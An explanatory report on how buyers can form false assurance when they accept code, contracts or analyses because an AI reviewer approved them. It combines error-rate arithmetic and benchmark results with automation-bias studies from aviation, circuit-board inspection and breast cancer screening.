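# False assurance when buyers accept work because an AI reviewer approved it

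## What an AI approval is and how a buyer comes to rely on it

An AI reviewer is an AI system that checks finished work, such as computer code, a draft contract or a financial analysis. It approves the work if it finds no problem serious enough to stop delivery. Buyers increasingly receive this approval with the work. The approval gives them some information about quality, but it can also lead them to check less and feel surer of the work than the evidence warrants.

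Suppose an online retailer hires a contractor to write a payments module, the part of its website that charges customers' cards and issues refunds. The contractor is the supplier, and the retailer is the buyer, which decides whether to accept the work. The module arrives with test results and a two-page report from an AI reviewer that ends "no blocking issues". The retailer's engineer has one day to check the delivery and a dozen other tasks to do. The module has one serious defect, which charges the card twice if the bank's reply comes late and the customer presses the button again.

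### How common AI review has become

The best records of AI review come from software development, mostly from GitHub, the website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A programmer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the main code. Coding agents, AI systems that write whole changes from a short instruction, now open pull requests too.

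Estimates of how much code AI writes depend on the method. In the open-source projects that *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) tracked, commits (saved changes) with an AI signature rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) puts the figure at 17% of pull requests in open-source AI research projects by mid-2026. Both figures count only visible traces of AI use, so they can miss AI-written code that a programmer pasted in. In a survey by DX, which sells software for measuring developers' productivity, developers at more than 500 organizations guessed that AI wrote about 30% of their merged code.

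Human code review has not sped up to match. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers showing that review time per pull request rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. *Code review bottlenecks* (2026), by John Wang, co-founder of the software company Assembled, reports that the company's median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16. Assembled then built an AI reviewer that approves low-risk changes.

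Many others also use AI reviewers. GitHub reported in a March 2026 post, *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, that its Copilot assistant's reviewer accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that more than 12,000 organizations ran it on every pull request. Independent counts vary with the sample. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) found an AI review on 8.8% of 2.8 million agent-written pull requests. That figure is probably too low, because they counted a review only if it carried an AI product's signature. The quarterly number grew from under a hundred in early 2025 to roughly 80,000 by that year's third quarter. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found an AI review on about 35% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's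 mark of popularity.

### From writing to use

A developer at the contractor describes the payments module to a coding agent and looks over the code it writes. The developer knows which parts the agent had to rewrite and which tests nobody wrote, but the retailer gets the code without that information.

An AI reviewer works from the code and whatever else its operator supplies. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, three Claude models judged patches (small code changes) to Django, a framework for building websites. The models received the original request, the code base and the patch, could run commands and write their own tests, and had to answer with a pass or a fail. The instructions allowed a fail only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. Remarks about security or performance counted as feedback, so a patch could pass with a security remark attached, which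 a retailer who reads "pass" on a payments module would probably not guess.

A reviewer that can run code may still rarely do so. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave review agents code changes with known bugs. The agents spent most of their steps reading and searching, and the best model ran code in 9.7% of its steps. Some agents missed bugs because they relied on a misleading description of the change.

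GitHub documents further limits of its Copilot reviewer:

- It skips dependency files, which list the outside software that a program relies on. A module that uses an outdated card-processing library could pass with that list unread.
- It runs at "Lite" or "Balanced" effort, and the estimated cost in AI credits ranges from five cents to five dollars a review.
- It reviews a pull request once unless someone changes the setting or asks for another review, so later changes may go unexamined.

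The same documentation advises users to add a human review.

Often no person checks the code. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61% of agent-written pull requests, and where there was a review, AI alone had supplied it in 59% of cases. AI-only review was nearly as common for human-written code. In projects with both kinds of author, it made up 58% of the reviewed agent-written pull requests and 53% of the reviewed human-written ones. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found more human review in a different sample. Among merged agent-written pull requests, the share without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual level for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work. The comparable figure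 for human-written ones was 21.5%. If the contractor works this way, the "human check" on the payments module is done by the same developer who instructed the agent.

The retailer's engineer sees the finished code, the test results and the report, but not the reviewer's settings or the warnings that the contractor dismissed. The manager who signs for the delivery may see only a line in an email stating that the code passed an AI review.

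That signature is acceptance, the buyer's act of taking the work as satisfying the contract. It changes the buyer's legal rights, including who pays for defects found later. The double charge comes to light perhaps months afterwards, when the bank's servers slow down on a busy shopping day and customers complain. It may not count as a latent defect, meaning one that a reasonable inspection at delivery would not have revealed, because an engineer who had simulated a slow bank would have found it.

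### Who runs the AI reviewer

In the example, the supplier runs the reviewer, so the retailer knows the verdict and perhaps the product's name, but not the effort level, the instructions or the number of attempts. Repeated runs of an AI judge can disagree, as Shen and colleagues note, so a supplier could repeat a failed review until it passed and send only the last report. The supplier may also control the instructions. According to GitHub, Copilot takes them from the branch under review, so a supplier can change them in the same pull request as the code. The retailer also doesn't usually learn whether the same product wrote and reviewed the code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with an AI review, and 208,145 of them had a review from the product that wrote them.

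If the retailer runs the reviewer itself, it picks the product, effort level and instructions, and it can read the full record of the review. It can also give the reviewer information about its own systems. That matters because the agents Yang and colleagues tested caught fewer bugs in proprietary code, where confirming a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. The retailer still does not know the contractor's reasons for the design, and it needs the source code, which some suppliers do not hand over.

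A person who relies on an AI approval may not know how a colleague set it up. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a setting, off by default, that counts Copilot's approval toward the number a project requires before a merge. Administrators can turn it on for a whole organization or a single project, and can limit it to certain files. By contrast, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that its own review tool "won't approve PRs" (pull requests) and that approval is "still a human call".

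A third party, such as an auditor, a software marketplace or an insurer, may also run the reviewer. The third party has less reason than the contractor to want a pass, though that depends on who pays it. The retailer may know the third party's published method but not which version of the module it examined or what it left out. Using an outside product does not by itself make a review independent. CodeRabbit, for example, is a bot that only reviews code. If the contractor installs it, chooses its settings and forwards the result, the retailer is relying on a supplier's review.

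### False assurance

Suppose contractors deliver 100 similar modules, 20 of which have a serious defect. An AI reviewer approves 10 of those 20, so its false acceptance rate, the share of defective items it approves, is 50%. It also rejects 8 of the 80 sound modules, so its false rejection rate, the share of sound items it rejects, is 10%. In total it approves 82 modules, of which 10 are defective. The remaining defect rate, the share of approved items that are defective, is about 12%.

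In general, if *d* is the share of defective items before review, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, then

remaining defect rate = *da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)).

False assurance is the amount by which this actual rate exceeds the buyer's estimate. A retailer who sees the approval and thinks that 3% of such modules are defective has a false assurance of about 9 percentage points. The reviewer is useful because it cut the risk from 20% to 12%, but the retailer's estimate fell much further than the risk. A retailer who estimated 12% would have no false assurance, and one who estimated 15% would be slightly too cautious and might pay for an unnecessary inspection.

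The numbers are invented, but a false acceptance rate near 50% is realistic for some kinds of defect. In every setting that Shen and colleagues tried, the AI reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, all of which had already passed a benchmark's ordinary tests.

A retailer with one module cannot measure its own false assurance, because that module either has a serious defect or does not. The 12% is a probability, which the retailer could estimate only from a record of many approved modules and the defects later found in them.

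A review with no comments is even harder to interpret than an approval. GitHub reported that its AI reviewer made no comment in 29% of reviews, and said this was deliberate because developers dislike weak comments. The absence of comments can therefore mean that the reviewer found nothing, or that it found something too uncertain to mention. A buyer who always assumes the former will tend to underestimate the remaining defect rate.

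### Complacency and automation bias

False assurance concerns what the buyer believes. Psychologists who study pilots and other machine operators have two terms for related behavior. Automation complacency is checking a task less because one thinks a machine is handling it. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice, or on its lack of a warning, instead of examining the matter oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

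The same definition separates two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. The retailer's engineer would normally test what happens when the bank replies late, but skips the test because the report mentions no such problem. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice from the machine. Suppose the AI reviewer wrongly marks a limit on refund amounts as redundant. If the engineer deletes the limit without checking the specification, which requires it, customers can get back more than they paid.

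Complacency and bias overlap, and both depend on attention. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. An engineer with many other tasks is in this position. Both experts and beginners become complacent, and simple practice does not eliminate the problem.

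*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both errors among 120 senior medical students prescribing drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, correct computer support reduced omission errors by 38.3% compared with no support, and incorrect support increased them by 33.3%. Students accepted false alerts 65.8% of the time.

An older experiment shows the benefit and harm of an aid more clearly. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 undergraduates do simulated flight tasks with 100 events that required a response. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events, and participants who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. The aid gave wrong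 instructions on six other events, and participants followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84, because the aid was right on most events.

These participants underestimated the aid. On average, they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They still missed events that people without the aid almost always caught. An engineer at the retailer could likewise have a low opinion of AI review and still skip the test for late bank replies.

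## How many defects remain after an AI reviewer approves

To avoid false assurance, the retailer needs a realistic estimate of the share of approved modules that still have a serious defect. This depends on the share of incoming modules that are defective (*d*), the reviewer's false acceptance rate (*a*) and its false rejection rate (*r*). Researchers have measured both error rates for some kinds of code, but the measurements for contracts and analysis are less complete.

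### Deriving the remaining defect rate

The formula for the remaining defect rate, *da* / (*da* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)), comes from counting the approved pile. A share *da* of all modules is defective but approved, and a share (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*) is sound and approved. Dividing the defective share by the whole pile is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence. Dividing it by the sound share instead gives a shorter version in odds, the number of defective modules for each sound one:

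odds after approval = odds before review × *a* / (1 − *r*).

The last fraction is the rate at which the reviewer approves defective work divided by the rate at which it approves sound work. Approval halves the odds of a defect if this fraction is 0.5 and leaves them unchanged if it is 1.

A reviewer with a 50% false acceptance rate approves half of the defective modules it checks, but usually less than half of the modules it approves are defective. A stricter reviewer can increase the share of approved modules that are defective if it rejects more sound modules without catching more defective ones, because the same number of defective modules remains in a smaller approved set.

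### Ninety patches to Django

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues measured both error rates on 90 patches that coding agents had written for Django. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that pairs real change requests with tests, and all 90 had passed those tests. The researchers then classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using a stricter set of tests, SWE-ABS, and a later check of every label.

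Three Claude 5.5 models, Opus (the strongest) and the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had no internet access, so they could not look up the official fix. The researchers registered their plan for Opus in advance and treat the results for the other two models as exploratory.

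| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Share of approved patches still wrong, if 16.7% were wrong before review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 (6%) | 12.5% |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 (6%) | 9.1% |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 (6%) | 8.8% |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 (6%) | 12.2% |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 (9%) | 11.6% |
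| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 (9%) | 9.7% |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 (6%) | 14.3% |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 (20%) | 13.8% |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 (11%) | 10.3% |

The best setting, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches and rejected 5.7% of the correct ones. Suppose it reviews 600 patches, 100 of them (16.7%) wrong. It approves about 45 of the wrong patches and 471 of the 500 correct ones, so about 9% of the 516 approved patches are still wrong. With Haiku at low effort, 14.3% of the approved patches would be wrong.

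The starting share of 16.7% comes from SWE-ABS, which rejects 1,162 of 6,973 test-passing Django patches. The retailer has no such count for its contractor, and the share of approved patches that are wrong depends heavily on that starting share. With the same reviewer, if the contractor got 5% of patches wrong, 2.5% of the approved patches would be wrong, rising to 17% at a starting share of 30% and almost a third at 50%. The report that arrives with the work could be identical in all these cases.

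The sample is small. With 25 acceptances out of 55, a standard 95% interval for the acceptance rate is about 33% to 58%. That uncertainty alone means the 9% could be anywhere from 6.5% to 11%. The verdicts did seem stable, since none changed when the researchers repeated 20 of the Opus reviews at high effort. A supplier is therefore less likely to be able to turn a failure into a pass by running this particular reviewer again, though 20 repeats cannot rule out that up to about 16% of verdicts would change.

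Raising Opus's effort setting from low to medium made a large difference to its reviews, but raising it from medium to high made almost none. At low effort, Opus passed 18 patches without writing any reasoning, and six of those patches were wrong. Every review without written reasoning, by any of the models, ended in a pass. A high-effort Opus review cost about 12 cents and a low-effort one about 4 cents, so a supplier saves very little by choosing low effort.

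### The dispute over what counts as wrong

The 45% depends on which patches count as wrong. SWE-ABS derives its tests from the official fix, so a test can check a detail that the issue didn't require, such as the exact text of a message. When Shen and colleagues rechecked the labels after the reviews, they changed eight from wrong to correct for reasons like this, and three from correct to wrong.

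The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required the behavior that the failing test checks. Its answer was yes for 6 of the 55 wrong patches, no for 32 and unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test because the researchers had found the defects by reading the code.

Opus at high effort accepted 17 of the 32 disputed patches but only 8 of the other 23, or 35%. Suppose all 32 disputed patches are really correct, and that the disputed share of such patches, 32 of 55, is the same for Django in general. Then only about 42 of the 600 patches in the example are wrong before review. The reviewer approves about 15 of these, and about 3% of the approved patches are wrong.

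That reading favors the reviewer. The model that judged the issues had also done a third of the reviews, and no person repeated its work. For this reviewer and these patches, the remaining defect rate is probably between 3% and 9%, unless the "correct" patches have defects that neither set of tests exposes.

The same dispute can arise over any delivery. If the retailer's specification says only that the module must charge cards and issue refunds, a reviewer could approve code that charges a card twice when the bank replies late, because the specification doesn't rule that out. The retailer and its customers would still call the double charge a defect.

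Across the nine settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times. They named the defect in 111 of those reviews and raised no concern in another 106. Language models classified the reviews, and no human checked the classifications. A retailer who receives only the word "pass" cannot tell whether the reviewer missed the double charge or noticed it and judged it outside the specification.

Some of the false rejections are doubtful too. In 18 of the 27 rejections of correct patches, the reviewer pointed to a real defect that the official fix also has.

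### Short programs with planted bugs

AI reviewers do far better on small, self-contained programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six models from six vendors judge short Python and Java functions against written requirements. When the models gave only a verdict, they accepted 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones. If one program in six were buggy before review, as in the Django example, only about 0.2% of the approved programs would be buggy.

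Earlier work reported a much higher false rejection rate. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that older models often rejected correct code, and did so more when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. By Farrag's calculation, those models rejected 60.7% of the correct programs on average under that fuller prompt. The newer models rejected 20.3% with the same programs and scoring. Farrag then tested the rejected programs with hand-picked counterexamples and found that many of those labeled "correct" failed on valid inputs. With corrected labels, the rate under the fuller prompt was 5.9%.

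Part of the gap between 1% and 45% is due to the kind of code. A short function comes with its whole requirement and the bug is within a few lines, while a patch to Django has to fit a large existing program. The Django patches had also passed a set of tests, which removed the wrong patches that were easy to catch.

Because of this selection, *d* and *a* in the formula are not independent. If the contractor tests its modules before the AI review, fewer defective modules reach the reviewer, but their defects are harder to spot. A buyer who combines the low defect rate of tested code with a false acceptance rate measured on untested code will underestimate the remaining defect rate.

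### Bugs that depend on distant code

Django is public, and Opus had memorized much of it. Given only the text of the issues, it reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes that did not already appear in the issue. This did not help it review patches. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues where it could recall the whole fix, compared with 31% where it could recall only part. The issues with fully recalled fixes may be harder to review, or Opus may have accepted patches because they looked like the fix it had memorized.

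An AI reviewer would not have such memories of a retailer's private code, but it also lacks knowledge that it needs to review that code. Yang and colleagues examined this with CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,800 review tasks, 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two proprietary code bases at one large company. They started from bugs that people had found and fixed, and traced each one to the pull request that contained it. Human reviewers had caught some of the bugs before the merge, while others were found only afterwards.

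For each task, a review agent receives the project and the pull request, with no hint that there is a bug. It lists its findings from most to least severe. The agent scores a hit if a panel of three language models judges that one of the top five findings describes the known bug.

Between February and July 2026, the best detection rate on the open-source tasks rose from 47.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) to 71.9% (Claude Opus 5). Newer models have appeared since, so the rate is probably higher now. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge, but only 64.2% of those that surfaced later. The lower rate is more relevant to the retailer, because the double charge has already got past the contractor. On the proprietary code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%.

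In the proprietary tasks, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tasks. Allowing for other factors, the odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for a visible bug as for one that required knowledge of other files, the project or the program's runtime behavior. This difference in visibility accounted for about a fifth of the drop. The rest may reflect specialized knowledge missing from the models' training data.

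The line in the payments module that charges the card may be good code. It becomes a defect only because another part of the retailer's website lets the customer press the button again after ten seconds and the bank treats the second request as a new payment. A reviewer reading that line has no particular reason to look up either fact.

The agents' records fit this explanation. In 95.6% of runs the agent opened the file with the defect, and in 80.2% it reported something about that file, but it identified the actual bug in only 56.2%. When an agent missed the bug, it had usually opened the right file but not understood what was wrong there. The agents seldom ran the code, so they missed evidence that a test might have given them. A misleading description of the work can also sway a reviewer.

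Agents found fewer bugs in larger changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of files. Half the changes in the open-source tasks were under about 190 lines. A complete payments module could easily be ten times that size, so an agent that reviews it in one go may well do worse than these figures suggest.

### From a list of findings to an approval

A detection rate of 71.9% does not imply a false acceptance rate of 28.1%, because the agents in CRBugBench did not approve or reject anything. Opus 5 wrote about six findings per review, and a matching finding counted as a detection whether or not it would have been serious enough to stop delivery. The Django reviews show that a reviewer can describe a defect and still approve the work.

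Somebody has to decide which findings block an approval. If any finding blocks it, few known bugs will get through, but a reviewer that always reports a finding will approve almost nothing. If only the first finding counts, Opus 5 catches 48.3% of the bugs that people found before the merge and 36.2% of those they found later.

Every task in CRBugBench contains a bug, so the benchmark cannot measure how often either rule would reject sound work. Without that false rejection rate, the formula cannot give a single remaining defect rate. With 16.7% of modules defective and a false acceptance rate of 28.1%, the remaining defect rate would be about 5% if the reviewer never rejected a sound module, and about 10% if it rejected half of them.

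A ranked list is also more useful to the retailer's engineer than an approval such as "no blocking issues", because it gives the engineer a few places in the code to check in the one day available.

### Contracts

Some AI models rarely overlook a contract clause when told what kind to look for. *ContractEval* (2025) measured how often models answered that a contract had no related clause when it had one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 1.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 2.5% and GPT 4.1 about 7%. Some smaller open models had much higher rates, including one above 30%.

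An open search for mistakes is harder. *ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the last check before signing, in which a lawyer looks for wrong cross-references, misused defined terms and inconsistent language. Experienced lawyers prepared the contracts. The benchmark has 3,014 items in 44 contracts, according to *Thomson* (2026), which also uses it. Only one model in *ContractScrub* reached an average detection rate of 75% across error types.

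These rates are per error, but an approval covers the whole document. Suppose a draft contract has eight errors and the AI reviewer finds 75% of them. The supplier corrects those six and runs the review again. The reviewer misses the same two errors again and approves the contract. The buyer receives a clean report on a contract with two errors, and the report may look more convincing because it mentions six corrections.

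ContractScrub mainly measures detection, on the reasoning that a lawyer can easily dismiss a false alarm. That is fair for a tool that helps a lawyer, but a high detection rate alone can make a useless approval look good. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in more than 7,500 contracts and tested models from 2024 and 2025. In one set, where the flaw was ambiguous wording that conflicted with the law, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 91.8% of the flawed contracts. But only 48.7% of the contracts it flagged were flawed, and only 48.1% of its verdicts were right.

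Together these figures imply that it also flagged about 95% of the sound contracts, so it approved about 8% of the flawed contracts and 5% of the sound ones. This makes the fraction in the odds formula greater than 1, which means that a flaw was slightly more likely after this model approved a contract. Current models may be far better, but a supplier who quotes only a 92% detection rate has not ruled out the same problem.

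Other omissions are matters of legal and commercial judgment, which are hard to count as errors. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) compared AI reviews of Japanese model contracts with checklists based on the published commentary. Claude Opus covered 47.8% of the checklist points. The checklists stressed consequences for young companies, such as the effect of a clause on a later sale or stock market listing. Training a model to spot planted problems did not help it find these consequences.

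### Financial and research analysis

Human reviewers also miss many errors. For *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in 973 financial documents, most of them Chinese. Human readers found 61% of the general errors, such as impossible dates. They found 45% of the errors in financial terms or rules and 44% of those in reasoning, such as a growth rate that contradicts a table.

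GPT-4o, now an old model, found 79%, 52% and 57% of the errors in the three groups, more than the humans found in each. It also raised many more false alarms. Between 28% and 43% of its flags were correct, depending on the group, compared with about 84% of the humans' flags. The comparison may favor GPT-4o because it helped create the errors.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran a similar test on newer models by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst, a commercial reviewing service, caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions. One paper, for example, no longer stated that it reported every measure the researchers had taken. A buyer of market research has the same problem if the analyst leaves out a survey question that gave an awkward answer.

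Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models caught nearly all of them, and the figure of 71 comes from a later, harder set. The detection rate on planted errors therefore depends heavily on who planted them, and nobody knows how closely these errors resemble those in real papers. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) examined AI reviewers' complaints about 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers in which nobody had planted an error. A panel judged only 3% of general complaints to be clearly false, but 30% of complaints about the mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These are shares of complaints, so they don't give the false rejection rate, which is the share of sound papers that are rejected. They do suggest that a rejection over a supposed mathematical error is worth checking.

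*When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) directly estimated the error rate that remained after four AI systems agreed. The systems searched US companies' annual reports for debt covenants (promises a company makes to its lenders) with a numerical threshold. Other AI models then read in full a sample of the reports where all four had found none. About 5% of such reports did state a threshold.

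The four systems together missed about one in eight of the reports that stated a threshold. The 5% is lower because most of the reports they cleared had no threshold. A lender who relies on the cleared reports needs the 5%, while someone choosing between AI systems would want the miss rate of one in eight. As with the Django patches, the result also depends on the definition. If only the plainest type of threshold counts, the 5% falls to about 1%.

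## How people inspect after a machine has checked first

An AI reviewer misses some defects, and the buyer's own inspection is the last chance to find them before acceptance. If the retailer's engineer inspects the payments module as carefully as they would have without the AI's approval, the AI review can only help. Researchers have tested whether people stay this careful, mostly with circuit boards, X-ray images and job applications. These tasks differ from code review, but experimenters can know which items are defective and control what the machine misses.

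### Where attention goes

The psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. If a machine seems to handle one task well, a person can get more done by focusing on the others.

Any hour the retailer's engineer spends on the approved module is taken from a dozen other jobs, some of which nobody has checked. Spending that hour elsewhere is often a good decision, but it is a bad one if the engineer overestimates the AI reviewer or if a missed defect would be very expensive. The engineer may not learn of the mistake for months, because skipping a check has no visible effect unless there was a defect to find.

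Expertise does not prevent this, probably because it mostly helps people judge what they are looking at. An engineer who has built five payment systems might recognize the double charge within minutes of reading the code that handles late replies, but must first decide to read it. Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second engineer at the retailer might therefore not solve the problem.

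### Effort on a shared task

People may also try less hard when someone else shares the work, even if they have nothing else to do. Psychologists call this social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek et al., 2023) summarizes research showing that it is stronger when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems unimportant, when the partner performs well and when the contributions duplicate each other.

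Several of these conditions apply to the retailer's engineer. The engineer is repeating a check that the AI reviewer has already made, apparently successfully. If the engineer misses the double charge, the contractor and the AI reviewer will have missed it too, so the engineer bears only part of the blame.

Social loafing can occur with only two people. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, pairs of people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. Second checkers who saw that their partners made almost no errors checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone.

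The first evidence on robots was weaker. Onnasch and Panayotidis had people fill gift bags with cotton balls alone, with a human partner, or with a robot partner. The numbers of bags and mistakes were about the same in each case, though people with a robot partner tended to report the least effort.

### The circuit-board experiment

Cymek and colleagues then tested a double check in which a robot appeared to inspect first. They asked 42 students to search images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone. The other received images on which Panda, an industrial robot arm, had apparently already put red marks around the defects. In fact, Panda only moved a webcam over trays of boards behind a partition, where the participants could hear it, and the experimenters added the marks.

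Everyone saw the same 320 images in four blocks of 80, and each block contained 24 defects. The images were blurred except inside a small square that the participant moved with the mouse, so the software could record how much of each board a person had uncovered and how long this took. In the first three blocks, the robot's marks showed every defect. In the fourth, they left out five of the 24. The session lasted about 90 minutes, and participants got no feedback on their performance.

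People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, missing 15%, while people checking after the robot found an average of 3.3, missing 34%.

Both groups uncovered roughly 90% of each image, and both sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11 as they gained practice. The researchers had predicted that people inspecting after the robot would search less of the board or search it faster, but they found neither. The formal comparisons cover only the first three blocks, but search times were also similar in the fourth. In a questionnaire afterwards, both groups reported putting in a lot of effort, feeling responsible for the task and doing a very good job.

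Cymek and colleagues suggest that when people inspected after the robot, they looked at the defects without really taking them in. They cite similar findings from other experiments. In one, people called up the information they needed to catch a computer's error, but missed the error and could not say afterwards what the information had been. In another, most pilots looked at the display that shows what the autopilot is doing, but did not notice that the autopilot was in the wrong mode for the situation.

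A log of time spent would not reveal this kind of loss. The retailer's records might show that the engineer opened every file in the payments module and spent four hours on them, and the engineer might honestly report a thorough inspection. The experiment kept more detailed records, and the two groups still could not be told apart from them. The experimenters could see the difference only because they knew where the five defects were and could count how many each person found.

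Social loafing may not be the cause. By the fourth block, people in the robot group had gone through 240 images without finding an unmarked defect, while people working alone had been finding defects throughout. Someone who keeps looking for something and never finds it may become worse at spotting it, even while trying just as hard. An engineer who inspects approved modules is in a similar position if most of them have no serious defect. Competing tasks can't explain the result, because the participants had only one task.

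The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 fits a one-sided test, which tests for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The study's preregistration makes a one-sided test easier to defend, but the result rests on five defects per person and a small group of students.

### When the AI misses a cancer

Radiologists who screen women for breast cancer also look for a rare problem, often with help from an AI. Studies of their work report sensitivity, the share of cancers they catch, and specificity, the share of healthy women they clear. A sensitivity of 80% means a false acceptance rate of 20%, and a specificity of 90% means a false rejection rate of 10%.

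The study most relevant to an AI approval tested how well people found cancers that the AI had not marked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of 10 readers from Britain's public breast screening program as they examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis by Sánchez (2026).

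AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported that the readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. Eye tracking therefore detected a change that mouse movements had not shown in the circuit-board experiment. False alarms did much less harm. The readers mostly recognized them and kept good specificity, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The study had only 10 readers and used cases chosen to include many AI errors, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in ordinary screening.

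Correct marks also change where people look, which can be useful. Hall (2025) describes a study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with and without AI. With AI, they looked longer at the areas with lesions and scored 4% higher on a measure of how well they told cancers from healthy cases. Their sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not change. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) presented this as AI helping radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. The same shift could explain the missed cancers in the British study, since looking more closely at marked areas leaves less attention for unmarked ones.

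An AI that gives a complete verdict can mislead even very experienced people. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion. For each mammogram, they saw a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

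When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among the moderately experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The very experienced group did best but still got more than half of these images wrong. The drop in practice may be quite different, because real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and no patient's health depended on these ratings.

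### Losing a vague suspicion

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) reports a study that used a real commercial AI. Three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had cancer. They worked in pairs, as in Swedish screening, and discussed any case that either reader found suspicious. They read the mammograms first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it.

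| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (of 379) | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Healthy women cleared (of 379) | 255 (67%) | 326 (86%) |
| Share of cleared women who had cancer | 22.0% | 22.6% |
| Average reading time | 21 seconds | 13 seconds |

With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed before and missed 39 that they had found before, so the number of women with cancer who received a "clear" result rose from 72 to 95. Because the radiologists also raised far fewer false alarms, a clear result was still about as reliable as before, and about 22% of the cleared women had cancer in either case. That figure is so high only because half of the women in the study had cancer.

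The individual readers changed their reading from suspicious to clear 168 times and from clear to suspicious only six times. About two-thirds of the changes to "clear" were correct. In 161 of the 168, the reader had first put the image in the lowest of the three suspicious categories, so readers seldom gave up a strong suspicion.

An engineer may behave the same way. The engineer would probably worry about a refund function that plainly pays out twice, regardless of the AI report. But a vague doubt about what happens when the bank replies late is much easier to drop after reading "no blocking issues".

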